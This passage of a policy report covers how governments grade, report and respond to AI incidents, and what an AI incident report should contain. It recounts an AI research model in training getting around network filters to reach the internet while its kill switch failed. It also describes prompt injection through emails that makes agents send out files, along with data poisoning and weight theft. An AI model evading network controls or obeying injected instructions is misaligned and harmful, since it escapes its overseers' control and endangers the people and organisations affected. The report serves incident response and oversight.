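| 5, moderate | Attack on a small organisation, or considerable risk to a medium-sized one | Regional or local police |
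| 6, localised | Attack on an individual, or early signs of one on a smaller organisation | Local police, or automated advice |

China's rules, in force since 1 November 2025, tie the reporting deadline to the incident's grade. They sort incidents into four grades by measures such as how long a system was down, how many people were affected, how much data leaked and how much money was lost. An operator of critical infrastructure has one hour to report an incident in the top three grades. For the top two, the authority that receives the report has half an hour to pass it to the national level. Operators therefore have to grade an incident almost as soon as they notice it, which is feasible for a power cut but hardly feasible for a model that may have been trained on poisoned data.

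None of these three scales has a criterion specific to AI. An official grading an incident doesn't have to ask what the model can do, whether its developer can still shut it down, or whether someone else now has a copy. Gomez and Machado's framework includes such questions, but it is a research proposal that no government has to use.

The American scale works fairly well for a stolen frontier model because it is based on what is likely to happen. If officials believed that a hostile state had the weights and could use them for hacking, they could rate the theft level 3 or above on the day they heard of it, before anyone was hurt. The British scale is harder to apply because several of its categories depend on the size of the victim. An attack on a gateway company with 20 staff looks like category 5 until someone finds out how many hospitals send their requests through it. A quiet theft of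 weights would probably rate low under the Chinese measures, unless an official judged it a serious threat to national security.

Officials could add AI criteria to the existing scale instead of creating a new one. They could rate an incident on that scale, then raise it by a level if the developer can't stop the system or recover the model. This would be crude, but it would bring the theft of a powerful model to senior people's attention without treating every injected prompt as an emergency.

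### Reporting an incident and stopping it

On 20 September 2026, an OpenAI research model in training got around the network filters and contacted a public chatbot on the internet. OpenAI's monitoring raised an alert within 15 minutes, and a staff member acknowledged it three minutes later. The automatic "kill switch" then failed. The run continued for another two and a half hours until engineers stopped it by hand, according to Tom's Hardware.

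Of the deadlines in the table, only the Chinese one might have helped during those hours. The company knew about the problem almost at once but couldn't stop the run. The Frontier Model Forum warns governments not to assume that a duty to report can replace the ability to respond, and this case supports the warning. A later report could still be important, because a government could learn from it that the switch for stopping the run had failed even though the alarm had worked.

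Jefferson Public Radio reports that the California panel would let state officials order an emergency shutdown if a company refused to contain a system that had gone wrong. Large developers would also have to show that they can shut down their models, which addresses the failure of 20 September more directly.

A shutdown needs a much higher threshold than a report. An unnecessary report wastes a few hours, but if the state switched off a model that 60 hospitals use to sort urgent scans, the resulting outage would itself be serious enough to report in Europe. The danger of leaving the model running would have to be clearly greater than the harm from that outage. Officials could judge this only if they knew who depended on the model, so the developer should state in its first report whether essential services use it.

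Companies can act on weaker evidence when the response is small. A developer that suspects its agents have reached the internet can cut their network access for an hour with little disruption, then restore it if the alert was false. It shouldn't have to decide first whether the event is legally significant.

### What a useful report contains

CISA's updated form, published on 9 November 2026, asks whether an incident involved malware, social engineering, hacking techniques or an insider. Its standard questions should help CISA compare reports and notice connections between incidents that look unrelated, according to MeriTalk (2026). Federal civilian agencies already have to report, but the form remains voluntary for other organisations until the CIRCIA rule takes effect.

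Some AI attacks don't fit the form's standard answers well. When a hidden instruction in an email makes an AI agent send out a file, one company might report it as hacking and another as social engineering, although social engineering normally means deceiving a person. CISA could then fail to match two reports of the same attack. Adding prompt injection, data poisoning and model theft to the answers would be a small change.

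The Coalition for Secure AI, an industry group, published a framework for responding to AI incidents in late 2025. It adapts the usual stages of incident response to AI systems and recommends keeping records that ordinary security logs often lack, such as prompts, the tools an agent used and changes to its stored memory. Combined with the cases earlier in the report, this suggests what an AI incident report should add to the ordinary questions:

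- **The exact model version**, and when it last changed. A provider can update a model without changing its name, so the name alone may not identify the version that failed.
- **The settings at the time**, including the developer's standing instructions to the model and any safeguards that were off. In OpenAI's July test this was one of the most important facts.
- **The text the model read before the event**, including emails, web pages and reference documents. An injected instruction will usually be somewhere in it.
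- **The agent's actions**, with times, the tools it used and the addresses it contacted.
- **The permissions and credentials** the agent had, including any it picked up along the way.
- **A fingerprint of the model file**, meaning a short code calculated from its contents. If the code differs from that of the approved version, someone or something has changed the file.
- **Other users of the same model or data**, as far as the company knows them.
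- **What the company doesn't know yet.**

An agent's written reasoning can also be useful, though it may not accurately explain why the model acted. A company should send a summary of these records and preserve the full versions. Few agencies could read the 70,000 messages and files that OpenAI's agents exchanged, but investigators may need to search them later. CISA's proposal would require an organisation to keep records of a reported incident for two years, according to Infosecurity Magazine.

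When a developer's agents attack another company, both companies should give the times, network addresses and credentials involved, so that an agency can match their reports.

A report with this much detail can be embarrassing, and prompts may contain customers' private information, so companies will want to know who can read it. CIRCIA protects reports from freedom of information requests and from use as evidence in enforcement actions. The protection doesn't cover the incident itself or answers that CISA obtains by subpoena, Frank Balonis of the security company Kiteworks told the magazine. In California, developers and members of the public file reports through a confidential portal, described on Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page. Large developers also use it to submit summaries of the catastrophic risks from using their models internally, normally every three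 months. Lawmakers could use this existing portal to collect periodic counts of lesser incidents too.

### Passing the warning on

An incident report can protect other organisations only if its contents are shared. The Frontier Model Forum distinguishes reporting, which usually goes one way from a company to an authority, from information sharing, in which companies, researchers and governments continually exchange what they know. Many American industries have information sharing and analysis centres, where members pass on details of attacks without waiting for a regulator.

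The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for a centre of this kind for AI, led by the Department of Homeland Security, to share threat information across critical infrastructure. Its value would depend largely on whether companies other than the big developers joined. If a supplier found that an outsider had tampered with the data behind its pump model, the centre could warn other water companies the same day, whether or not the event met anyone's threshold. That would require the water companies to be members and the supplier to be confident that its warning would not count against it as an admission.
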